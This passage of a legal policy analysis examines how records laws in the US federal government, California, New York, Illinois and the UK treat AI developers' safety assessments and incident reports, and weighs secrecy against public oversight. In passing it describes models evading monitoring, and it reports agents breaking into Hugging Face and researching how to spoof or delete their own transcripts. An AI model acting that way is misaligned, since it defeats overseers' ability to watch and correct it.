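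The office would probably win if a requester argued that the summaries are therefore not exempt. Section 1421 requires large developers to have a framework for assessing the risks of internal use, so an assessment under that framework is arguably made "pursuant to" § 1421, wherever the developer files the summary. The Act also requires the office to let developers submit summaries "confidentially", a provision that would have little effect if anyone could then obtain them.

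New York allows more sharing of these records within government than California does. The office may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and any "report" it sends is exempt from FOIL. A state agency that receives an incident report from the office can therefore withhold its copy. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a shared summary, because the same paragraph of the law refers to "reports" and "summaries" separately.

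New York will also keep receiving incident reports if it lets developers follow a federal reporting standard. Developers that choose this option must send the office a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities, which California does not require. The copies should be exempt, since developers would be submitting them under § 1422.

Several other records fall outside the exemption. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), as introduced in January, requires large developers to file disclosure statements that name their owners and contacts. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without the contact details, but the bill does not exempt the statements from FOIL. The bill also lets the office consider requiring more filings, such as follow-up information after an incident. If the office required these under its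 separate rulemaking power, the exemption in § 1422 might not cover them.

### New York's ordinary trade-secret exception

To withhold records outside the exemption, the office would have to use FOIL's general exceptions, listed in the New York State Senate's *Section 87 Access to agency records*. An agency needs a "particularized and specific justification" to refuse access and cannot refuse solely because of the type of record.

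New York's most useful exception for developers covers trade secrets. It also covers other information that a business submits, or that an agency derives from what a business supplied, if release would cause "substantial injury" to the business's competitive position. The statute's injury requirement is much like the one the US Supreme Court removed from federal law in 2019. State courts look to federal decisions on Exemption 4 for guidance, but they can't ignore the wording of their own statute.

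A 2025 case shows that a company can meet this requirement even when the information concerns a public hazard. In July 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that telephone companies had left thousands of miles of lead-covered cable around the country. New York's Public Service Commission asked Verizon for an inventory of its cables in the state. Four days after Verizon supplied one, a *Journal* reporter requested it.

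New York's Public Service Commission agreed to withhold the locations of lead-covered cables that Verizon had found, but decided to release how much cable there was and whether it was overhead, underground, underwater or inside buildings. Verizon sued and won, and the Appellate Division, Third Department, upheld that result in *Matter of Verizon N.Y. Inc. v New York State Pub. Serv. Commission* (2025).

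The judges explained that trade secrets are exempt without proof of injury, while other business information is exempt only with such proof. They then considered how valuable the inventory would be to competitors and what it would cost them to get the information another way. A Verizon manager had sworn that several people spent two months compiling it, and that rivals could not reproduce it from public sources or by inspecting the network. Competitors could use it to tailor their own services or to tell customers that Verizon's network was dangerous, and one had already tried something similar. The judges found that this went beyond "mere embarrassment". They did not weigh the public's interest in knowing about the lead, which the exception does not require them to do.

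An AI developer could make the same argument about an unpublished finding that its internal coding model evades monitoring. Rivals cannot test that model, and they could use the finding to win over worried customers. The argument would be weaker for a commercially available model, which rivals could test themselves.

Two other FOIL exceptions could matter. An agency may withhold a record if its release could endanger someone's life or safety, which might apply to instructions for making a weapon. It may also withhold information whose release would jeopardize the security of its own computer systems, or those of an entity that has shared information with it. This would help a developer whose summary describes weaknesses in its own network. If the summary described how a model breaks into other companies' networks, the life and safety exception might fit better, provided the attack could hurt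 people.

A different exception covers the office's internal memos. It protects communications within and between agencies, but not factual tabulations, instructions that affect the public, or final decisions. A staff member's opinion of a developer's incident report would usually stay private, while a table counting incidents by type would not.

### How a developer can object in New York

The New York State Senate's *Section 89 General provisions relating to access to records; certain cases* gives companies a stronger position than the federal rules do. A company that is legally required to submit information to a state agency can request the trade-secret exception in writing, with reasons. The agency must keep the information secret until 15 days after a final decision on that claim, so the company does not need an emergency court order to block release while officials decide.

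If someone later requests the information, the process works as follows:

1. The agency tells the company that it is reviewing the claim, and the company has ten business days to explain why it still needs the exception.
2. The agency decides within seven business days.
3. If the company loses, it has seven business days to appeal within the agency, which must rule within ten.
4. If it loses again, it has 15 days to sue. The judge must hear the arguments within 45 days.

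The company has the burden of proof unless the agency withholds the information under the trade-secret exception and the requester sues. In that case, the agency has the burden.

A developer filing under the RAISE Act should also claim the trade-secret exception, even though the Act already exempts its main filings. Under FOIL, an agency "may" withhold exempt records but doesn't have to, so the office could release them. The procedure above applies to companies that have claimed the trade-secret exception or identified information about critical infrastructure. A developer that relied on the RAISE Act alone might have no clear right to notice or to challenge the release.

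### What Illinois receives from the annual audits

Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The act requires quarterly summaries of internal-use assessments, and incident reports within 72 hours, as in New York. The summaries go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Incident reports go to that agency and the state Attorney General.

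Illinois also requires independent audits, which California lawmakers considered and dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain what information the auditor reviewed. The audit therefore mainly covers whether a company follows its safety procedures, though it may also discuss the results of dangerous-capability tests.

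The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the state normally won't. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for access, the developer may still redact the report.

The redacted report is not exempt from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act, but a records request would add little because the same text must appear on the developer's website. SB 315 exempts five kinds of record:

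- incident reports submitted to the agency or the Attorney General;
- reports of internal-use assessments;
- any unredacted audit report in the state's possession;
- an auditor's notes, working papers and similar materials, if the state obtains them; and
- reports from employees who manage incident risks.

The exemption for unredacted reports would matter if a developer volunteered one or the Attorney General obtained one in an investigation. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so a copy should exist if investigators ask for it.

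The Act requires the developer to publish the redacted version and separately exempts only the unredacted one. Officials might still try to withhold the redacted version as "materials" an auditor prepared, but that reading makes little sense.

The developer's choice of what to redact therefore matters more for public access. As under SB 53, the developer may redact for reasons such as trade secrets and security, but it must generally justify each redaction. For example, if an auditor found that a company had skipped a required cyber test before releasing a model, the company could redact the technical details of the test, but it would struggle to justify redacting the fact that it skipped it. If the company hid that fact anyway, a reader could not sue under SB 315, which creates no private right of action. Only the Attorney General can seek the Act's penalties, which are up to $1 million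 for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Illinois exemption also has a cross-reference problem. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the rules on employee reports are in Section 20. Section 30 contains only a statement that the Act's duties add to those in other laws. A judge would probably treat the reference to Section 30 as a mistake, since the exemption would otherwise cover no employee reports. The reference for internal-use assessments is correct, so Illinois avoids New York's problem.

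SB 315 amends the state's Freedom of Information Act to refer to these five exemptions, which officials can use without showing that release would cause harm. To withhold anything else, such as the agency's own analysis or a developer's annual disclosure statement, they would need one of the Act's ordinary exemptions.

### Where a UK request goes

The UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives anyone, including people outside the country, a right to ask for information that a public authority holds. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before and after release, is not a separate authority. It now lists itself as part of the Cabinet Office, so requests for its records go there. On July 21, 2026, the government announced that it would abolish the institute's previous parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and move responsibility for the institute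 to the Cabinet Office (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026).

The Cabinet Office normally has 20 working days to answer, though it can take longer to weigh the public interest. It must release any information that is not exempt, even if other parts of the same document are exempt.

### Information given in confidence: section 41

Section 41 covers information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which a person could sue. English courts usually start with three conditions from *Coco v A.N. Clark (Engineers) Ltd* (1968): the information is confidential in nature, the recipient received it in circumstances that created a duty of confidence, and the recipient uses it without permission. For commercial information, the use normally has to harm the person who supplied it.

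A developer's private test report, sent to the institute under a nondisclosure agreement, would probably meet these conditions. As with Exemption 4, the institute's own scores would not qualify, except for any parts that reveal information the developer supplied.

### Commercial interests, national security and public affairs

The other UK exemptions can apply regardless of who produced the information, so the institute has more ways than CAISI to withhold its own findings.

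Section 43 exempts trade secrets and information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. If the institute found that a model's safeguards were easy to defeat, it could argue that releasing the finding would make the developer lose customers. It would need to explain how, and the explanation would be less convincing if outside researchers had already published the same weakness.

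Section 24 exempts information when withholding it is necessary to safeguard national security. Unlike FOIA's Exemption 1, it does not require officials to have classified the record. The institute could therefore withhold working attack instructions that its own testers wrote, whereas CAISI may be able to protect such material only by classifying it. A minister can sign a certificate that is conclusive evidence that section 24 applies, although a requester can challenge it before a tribunal. If GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, supplied part of a cyber evaluation, section 23 would separately exempt that part.

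Section 36 protects the effective conduct of public affairs. It applies if a "qualified person" reasonably believes that release would inhibit frank advice or discussion, or otherwise hinder the authority's work. For a government department, the qualified person is a minister. A minister might conclude that developers would stop giving the institute early access if their results became public. This argument is strongest if developers are free to withdraw, and weaker for information they routinely publish.

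### The UK public-interest test

Sections 24, 36 and 43 are "qualified" exemptions. Even when one applies, the authority may withhold the information only if, in all the circumstances of the case, the public interest in maintaining the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must release the information.

Timing can change the outcome. Suppose the institute discovers in May that an unreleased model can break into software that runs water plants. Publishing the details then would help attackers, so the public interest clearly favors secrecy. By November, the software's maker has fixed the flaw and the developer has released the model. The public now has good reason to know whether the government raised concerns before the release, so the institute might have to disclose its warning while still withholding the attack steps.

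Sections 41 and 23 are "absolute" exemptions, so the public-interest test does not apply to them. The public interest still matters under section 41, because a person who reveals a secret can sometimes defend a breach-of-confidence claim by showing that disclosure served the public. But section 41 requires a strong enough reason to override the duty of confidence, whereas section 43 requires the authority to show that secrecy is better for the public. A developer would therefore rather have the institute rely on section 41.

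### Requests to the institute and rulings so far

The Information Commissioner, the UK's records regulator, does not appear to have ruled on a request for the institute's evaluation results, and no such request seems to have attracted public attention. Two decisions about DSIT, the institute's former parent department, give a rough idea of how the Commissioner might approach a dispute.

The closer case concerns a request for records of ministerial meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment by its cloud-computing business. DSIT released some information and withheld the rest, citing sections 36, 40 (personal data) and 43. In December 2025, the Commissioner rejected the complaint about DSIT's use of sections 36 and 43, according to the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025). Safety tests differ from investment talks, however, because the public has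 a stronger claim to know about a dangerous model than about a company's negotiating position.

In the other case, DSIT first withheld a report entirely under section 24, the national security exemption. It released a redacted version while the Commissioner was investigating, and the Commissioner accepted the redactions in November 2025 (ICO, 2025). The requester lost the ruling but still got a version of the report, which was most of what a complaint could realistically achieve.

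The government has also been cautious about disclosure in other settings. A member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their latest models, as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied on January 14, 2026 that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing because of commercial and security sensitivities. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. Narayan added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, had earlier written in a review of its first year that it could not release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

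Neither statement is a decision under the Freedom of Information Act. If someone requested a report on an unreleased model, the Cabinet Office might refuse to confirm whether it had the report. The Act allows this when confirmation would cause the harm an exemption guards against. The refusal would be hard to defend if the developer had already announced the testing.

A requester who disagrees with a refusal normally asks the authority to review it, then complains to the Commissioner, and can then appeal to a tribunal. A developer that wants to stop a release has no equivalent route under the Act and would have to go to court, most likely to seek an injunction for breach of confidence.

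### One cyber report under five sets of law

Suppose a developer finds that an unreleased model its engineers already use can break into well-defended computer networks. The developer sends a confidential report to CAISI and the UK institute for voluntary testing, and nobody publishes the finding. California, New York and Illinois receive the finding only in a quarterly summary of internal-use risks, because their laws do not require the full report.

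| Jurisdiction | Main exemption | Must officials show harm? | Can the public interest override it? | Who can sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Exemption 4; Exemption 1 if officials classify the report | For Exemption 4, yes, unless another law forbids release; courts disagree about what harm counts. Exemption 1 requires expected damage to national security | No | The requester; the developer, through a reverse-FOIA suit |
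| California | SB 53's exemption for internal-use assessments | No | No | The requester; probably the developer, since the need-to-know rule appears to forbid release |
| New York | RAISE Act exemption, despite its faulty cross-reference; otherwise FOIL's trade-secret exception | Not under the RAISE Act; under FOIL, yes, unless the information is a trade secret | No | The requester; the developer, if it claimed the trade-secret exception |
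| Illinois | SB 315's exemption for internal-use assessments | No | No | The requester; unclear for the developer |
| United Kingdom | Section 41; also sections 24, 36 and 43 | Section 41 requires an actionable breach of confidence; sections 36 and 43 require likely harm; section 24 requires a national-security need | Yes for sections 24, 36 and 43; under section 41, only as a defense to breach of confidence | The requester can complain to the Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal; the developer can seek an injunction |

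## Whether exemptions bring governments more information, and what the public loses

Supporters of exemptions for AI safety assessments mainly argue that attackers could use some of the results and that developers will tell officials more if they expect secrecy. The argument about attackers is clearly right for small parts of many reports. The argument about developers is plausible but hard to test, and it is weakest for the state laws with the broadest exemptions.

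### Why secrecy might help

Suppose an unreleased model gets past its developer's monitoring software in 3 of 200 trials. If the developer expects its report to become public, it might tell CAISI only that such failures are rare. If it expects the report to stay secret, it might also send the three transcripts, its engineers' competing explanations and a list of tests it has not run yet, which would make the report much more useful to officials.

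The Congressional Research Service reported that, before the Supreme Court decided *Argus Leader* in 2019, critics of the old competitive-harm test argued that it discouraged companies from giving information to the government. After the ruling, the Service predicted that some companies might become more willing to share, but it gave no figures.

A federal official has made a similar claim about AI. GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts what companies share from FOIA and limits lawsuits over it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) quotes a senior administration official as saying in July 2026 that if Congress did not renew the Act, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". The official was presumably trying to persuade Congress to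 renew it, and the remark doesn't show whether companies worry more about records requests or lawsuits.

The argument that disclosure could help attackers needs less evidence. Officials plainly should not release working attack code or instructions for getting past a model's filters. But this justifies withholding only those passages, not the date of a test or the fact that a model failed it.

An exemption also doesn't stop hackers from stealing a report, so a government that collects more confidential reports needs better security. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that commentators have raised concerns about concentrating vulnerability reports on a single platform, which could itself become a target.

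Another possible reason to keep some test questions private is that a developer could train its model to pass a published test. But Jake Taylor, whom Protect Democracy describes as CAISI's founding director, argued in August 2026 that the government should set up public, standardized testing tools. He thinks the benefit of trusted, independent standards outweighs the risk of disclosure. An agency could publish its methods and sample questions while withholding the other questions.

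### When the law requires the report

A developer that dislikes publicity can withdraw from voluntary testing, which gives governments a reason to promise secrecy. Much of that reason disappears when a statute requires the developer to report, because it cannot lawfully refuse.

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give their broadest protection to filings that developers must make. For records from CAISI's voluntary program, officials usually have to justify each passage they withhold. If exemptions were meant only to encourage sharing, lawmakers would have done better to give the broader protection to voluntary submissions.

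Defenders of the state laws can reply that requiring developers to report does not make them candid. In California, developers write their own summaries of assessments they designed themselves, and an official who has never used the model can hardly tell what is missing. A developer that feared publication could write less. It could also test less, since it only has to summarize the assessments it carries out.

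This is a fair point, but lawmakers can address it in other ways. From 2028, outside auditors in Illinois will check whether large developers have substantially complied with their reporting duties. A developer there that left something out would risk an auditor noticing, whether or not the public could read the summary. The case for secrecy is stronger in California, where lawmakers dropped the audits.

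Congress could also make federal testing compulsory. According to Faegre Drinker, Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) would replace voluntary access with a mandatory National Security Agency review, backed by penalties. Officials would no longer need to promise secrecy to get developers to take part. But the public might not see more of the results, because the agency would probably classify many of them.

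### What outsiders cannot check

Suppose a developer warns CAISI in May that its model can break into the software that runs water plants, then releases the model in August. Officials may have insisted on a fix, or they may have misread the report or never opened it. If the warning and the response both stay secret, the public can't tell which happened.

Outside researchers also can't judge whether the government's tests were any good. A low score on a hacking test might mean the model is fairly safe, or that the testers gave it too little time and poor tools. No one can compare how officials treated rival companies without seeing what each one submitted and what officials asked of it.

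The declarations that Protect Democracy filed with its lawsuit over the White House review give more concrete examples, but they were written to persuade a judge to order fast disclosure. They also concern the framework's rules and participants, not test results.

In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Becker (2026), who represents part of Silicon Valley in the California Senate, said that legislators had to decide whether to match, add to or depart from federal AI rules that none of them could read. The Senate was about to vote on SB 813, a bill under which the state would designate independent organizations to verify AI systems. Standards under the bill might cover cybersecurity and how far a model can act on its own, which the federal framework reportedly covers too.

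Becker contrasted this with how California wrote its own bill. When consumer advocates opposed a liability provision in an earlier version, legislators removed it in public, and the advocates withdrew their opposition. The governor signed SB 813 in September, before anyone outside the review had seen the federal text. Secrecy did not stop the state from legislating, but the people who carry out the law had to guess how it fits with federal policy.

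Journalists' main difficulty is checking what officials tell them. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix in Support of Plaintiff's Motion*, Hendrix (2026) wrote that his publication, Tech Policy Press, could not compare the government's statements with the framework's text or tell readers which companies were taking part. It also wanted to investigate whether access had favored "government insiders or benefactors" but could not, though Hendrix did not claim that any favoritism had occurred. He also wrote that people who know the framework's contents are expected to keep them confidential, so reporters can't easily rely on them instead.

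Two investors complained that they could not plan around rules they had not read. One of them, Tom Chavez, helps run a firm that founds and funds startups. He wrote in *Declaration of Tom Chavez in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Chavez, 2026) that his earlier companies had coped with strict privacy laws because they could read them. He argued that a secret framework favors large companies, which already know what is in it. However, he wrote that his firm was about to finance two new AI companies, so the secrecy had not stopped him from investing.

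The other investor, Griff Bohm, backs companies that measure and verify the safety of AI systems. Protect Democracy quotes him as saying that withholding the framework deprives these companies of the specification they would organize around. This is the investors' most important point for safety, because the government may have fewer outside testers if companies don't know what it wants tested.

*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) describes how Legion LegalTech, Rothrock's company, lost access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The company, which makes software for litigators, could not use the model for 18 days after the Commerce Department's directive to Anthropic. The capability that reportedly worried officials was still available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Access to Mythos 5, Anthropic's other suspended model, returned first for about 100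 organizations on an unpublished list.

Rothrock wrote that he could not tell from the outside whether officials had made a neutral security judgment or an arbitrary one. He conceded that the records might show "considered, even-handed criteria applied uniformly". He had also filed his own FOIA requests in June. The first agency to reply took 58 days, and its reply only refused to speed up its answer.

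These statements are convincing about what outsiders don't know. The government's refusal letter in October does not explain what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers, as Bot Mutiny noted. The statements are weaker on the resulting losses, because Becker, Hendrix, Chavez and Rothrock had not read the framework and could only guess how much it would help them. Chavez and Rothrock have business reasons for wanting it, and Rothrock's company had sued the government over the June suspension. Hendrix and Chavez also describe the federal review in almost identical words, which suggests that lawyers supplied that part.

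The declarations make a better case for publishing the review's rules than for publishing its test results. A rule about how long the government may keep a model applies to every developer that takes part, and publishing it need not reveal anyone's secrets. A test report is more likely to contain one company's private information. But Becker would need at least some of the results to learn whether the review had caught anything dangerous.

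### How much the evidence shows

The best evidence would compare what companies tell the government with and without a promise of secrecy. Agencies' annual FOIA reports count how often they use each exemption, but those counts cannot provide this comparison. A jump in the use of Exemption 4 after 2019 would suggest that *Argus Leader* led agencies to withhold more, but it would not show whether companies had sent them more. One use of the exemption may also cover a single price or a thousand pages, and the total can rise just because more people ask for business records.

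The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act offers something closer to an experiment, because it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025. If companies sent far fewer threat reports during those weeks and resumed when Congress restored the Act, that would support the argument for secrecy. But the drop would be hard to interpret, because companies lost their protection from lawsuits along with the exemption, and much of the federal government was shut down during the lapse.

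CAISI's history fits a moderate version of the argument. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing in May 2026, when CAISI was still publishing some assessments, so developers evidently did not need a complete ban on publication before joining. But the two published evaluations that Senator Budd later cited covered Chinese models, and CAISI's agreements with leading developers provided for confidential sharing of results. Those developers may well have cared about secrecy for their own results.

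The halt in publication that began in June could provide another test of whether secrecy makes developers more candid. If it does, they should have given CAISI more models or fuller reports since then. CAISI could let outsiders roughly check this by publishing the number of models and reports it received each quarter, without revealing their contents.

Developers sometimes disclose embarrassing findings anyway. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each published an account. METR found that the agents had researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts", according to Protect Democracy. But Hugging Face could have disclosed the attack itself, so the case is weak evidence that a developer would publish an alarming test result that nobody else knew about.

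All this supports protecting private details that a developer volunteers, and attack instructions from any source. It gives much less support to exempting an entire report that the law requires.

### Criticism of the 2019 ruling

Much of the scholarly criticism concerns business information in general, but it applies directly to AI. In *Business Secrecy Expansion and FOIA*, Varadarajan (2021) predicted that the *Argus Leader* ruling would "dramatically expand" the information companies could give the government and still keep from the public. She examined the ruling alongside trade secret law, under which companies have made broad claims over things like voting machine software. An AI developer could make a similar claim about the tests it runs on a model that hospitals or police use.

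Three years later, in *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024), Varadarajan wrote that the decision had made it easier for firms to hide damaging information, including evidence of health risks and of failures by the agencies that oversee them. She also saw promise in two recent appeals court decisions that interpret the exemption more narrowly. Requesters can already cite *Seife* and the CREW decision on execution drugs, though neither is likely to help much with a developer's own safety tests.

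Public Citizen's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* describes how the consumer group told the Supreme Court that it and others had used FOIA to obtain vital health and safety information that originated outside the government, and that a broad reading of the exemption would put such information at risk. Cause of Action Institute's *Recent FOIA Exemption 4 decision highlights problems with SCOTUS's holding* also criticizes the ruling. That watchdog had led an ideologically diverse coalition in the case, so the objection comes from more than one political side.

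According to the Congressional Research Service, the Food Marketing Institute, the grocers' trade group that won the case, argued that the old test had no basis in the statute's text and that courts applied it inconsistently. The Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, filed a brief supporting the group. The ruling led many lower courts to apply a much simpler test, according to Arnold & Porter's *Argus Leader After A Year In The Wild* (2021).

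A simpler test helps a company deciding whether to send the government a sensitive report. It doesn't answer Public Citizen's concern, because agencies can withhold information about a hazard under a clear rule as easily as under a confusing one. The trade group had also offered the justices a fallback position that would have let an agency withhold information if there was a reasonable possibility of commercial harm, such as lost sales. That would have made withholding easier while keeping harm in the definition of "confidential".

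The Justice Department's guidance after the ruling gives agencies a partial remedy. If an agency tells a company in advance that it will publish information, the company can't later claim that the information is confidential. CAISI could tell developers before testing starts that it will publish an overall risk rating within 90 days of a model's release. Some developers might refuse to take part on those terms, but their refusal would at least show how much they value confidentiality.

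### Agencies' power to disclose secrets

In *Publicizing Corporate Secrets*, Morten (2023) examines what agencies may choose to reveal. He argues that they have much more power to disclose companies' secrets than people commonly believe, according to the blog Written Description (2022). Their power depends on the statute that Congress wrote for each agency, and many of those statutes do not forbid disclosure. Under pesticide law, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency may reveal a pesticide's formula even if it contains trade secrets, according to JD Supra's *When Algorithms Meet Regulators*.

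Under Morten's proposal, an agency can create what he calls a "garden", where it lets in only certain users and allows only certain uses, instead of posting everything online. For instance, university researchers might read a developer's full test report at CAISI after signing a contract that forbids them to use it commercially or pass it to a rival. They could then check whether the tests were sound.

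This would answer the objection about bad testing better than a redacted report would. But a researcher who found something alarming might not be free to tell anyone, and officials could favor researchers who were unlikely to embarrass them. Because of the Trade Secrets Act, CAISI would also need the developers' consent or legal authority from Congress.

*The Public History of Trade Secrets* draws on largely forgotten Supreme Court cases to argue that lawmakers can sometimes require companies to disclose corporate secrets as a condition of taking part in a market. On that view, Congress could require a developer to publish certain safety results before it sells a model. Such a law would not depend on developers' willingness to share, but it would cover only models they want to sell, not those they use internally.

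### Four ways to limit an exemption

Congress can make an exemption expire, as it has with part of Exemption 5. Agencies can't use the deliberative-process privilege for records that are 25 years old or more, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. The law on cooperative research lets a laboratory protect jointly produced results from disclosure for up to five years. Either period is too long for a test score on a model that people may stop using within a year, but instructions for making a pathogen could stay dangerous for decades.

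Tying the time limit to an event would be better. An exemption for test scores could end when the developer releases the model, with a separate rule for attack instructions. Lawmakers would also need a backup date, or the results for a model that is never released would stay secret forever.

The UK's test for commercial and security information is one version of a public-interest override, and *Fixing FOIA* (2021) looks to Canada and South Africa for others. The US has a narrower version in the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Secretary release protected information if doing so is in the national interest. That leaves the decision to an official whose department may look bad if the record is released.

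A judge or an independent regulator could decide instead. Developers would then find it harder to predict what would stay secret, and some might share less. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by limiting the override to serious dangers and excluding training methods and attack code.

Illinois will require a public summary of each audit, but the developer chooses what to put in it. California has Cal OES summarize incident reports, but only in anonymized and aggregated form. Few companies are large enough to be covered by most of SB 53, so a detailed account of an incident might identify the developer. To avoid that, officials may write summaries too vague to be useful.

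An agency-written summary that names each model would be more useful. For each one, officials could list the risks they tested for, say whether the model crossed a danger threshold, and describe what they asked the developer to do about it. Readers could then check whether officials had acted on a warning, without learning how to carry out an attack.

SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to the Legislature but does not require it to. FOIA's exemptions do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, but that rule does not help state legislators such as Becker.

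A committee that can read the full record can ask why officials ignored a warning, in a closed session if the details are dangerous. But its members may not be free to tell voters what they read, and a committee controlled by the president's or governor's allies may prefer not to raise the question.
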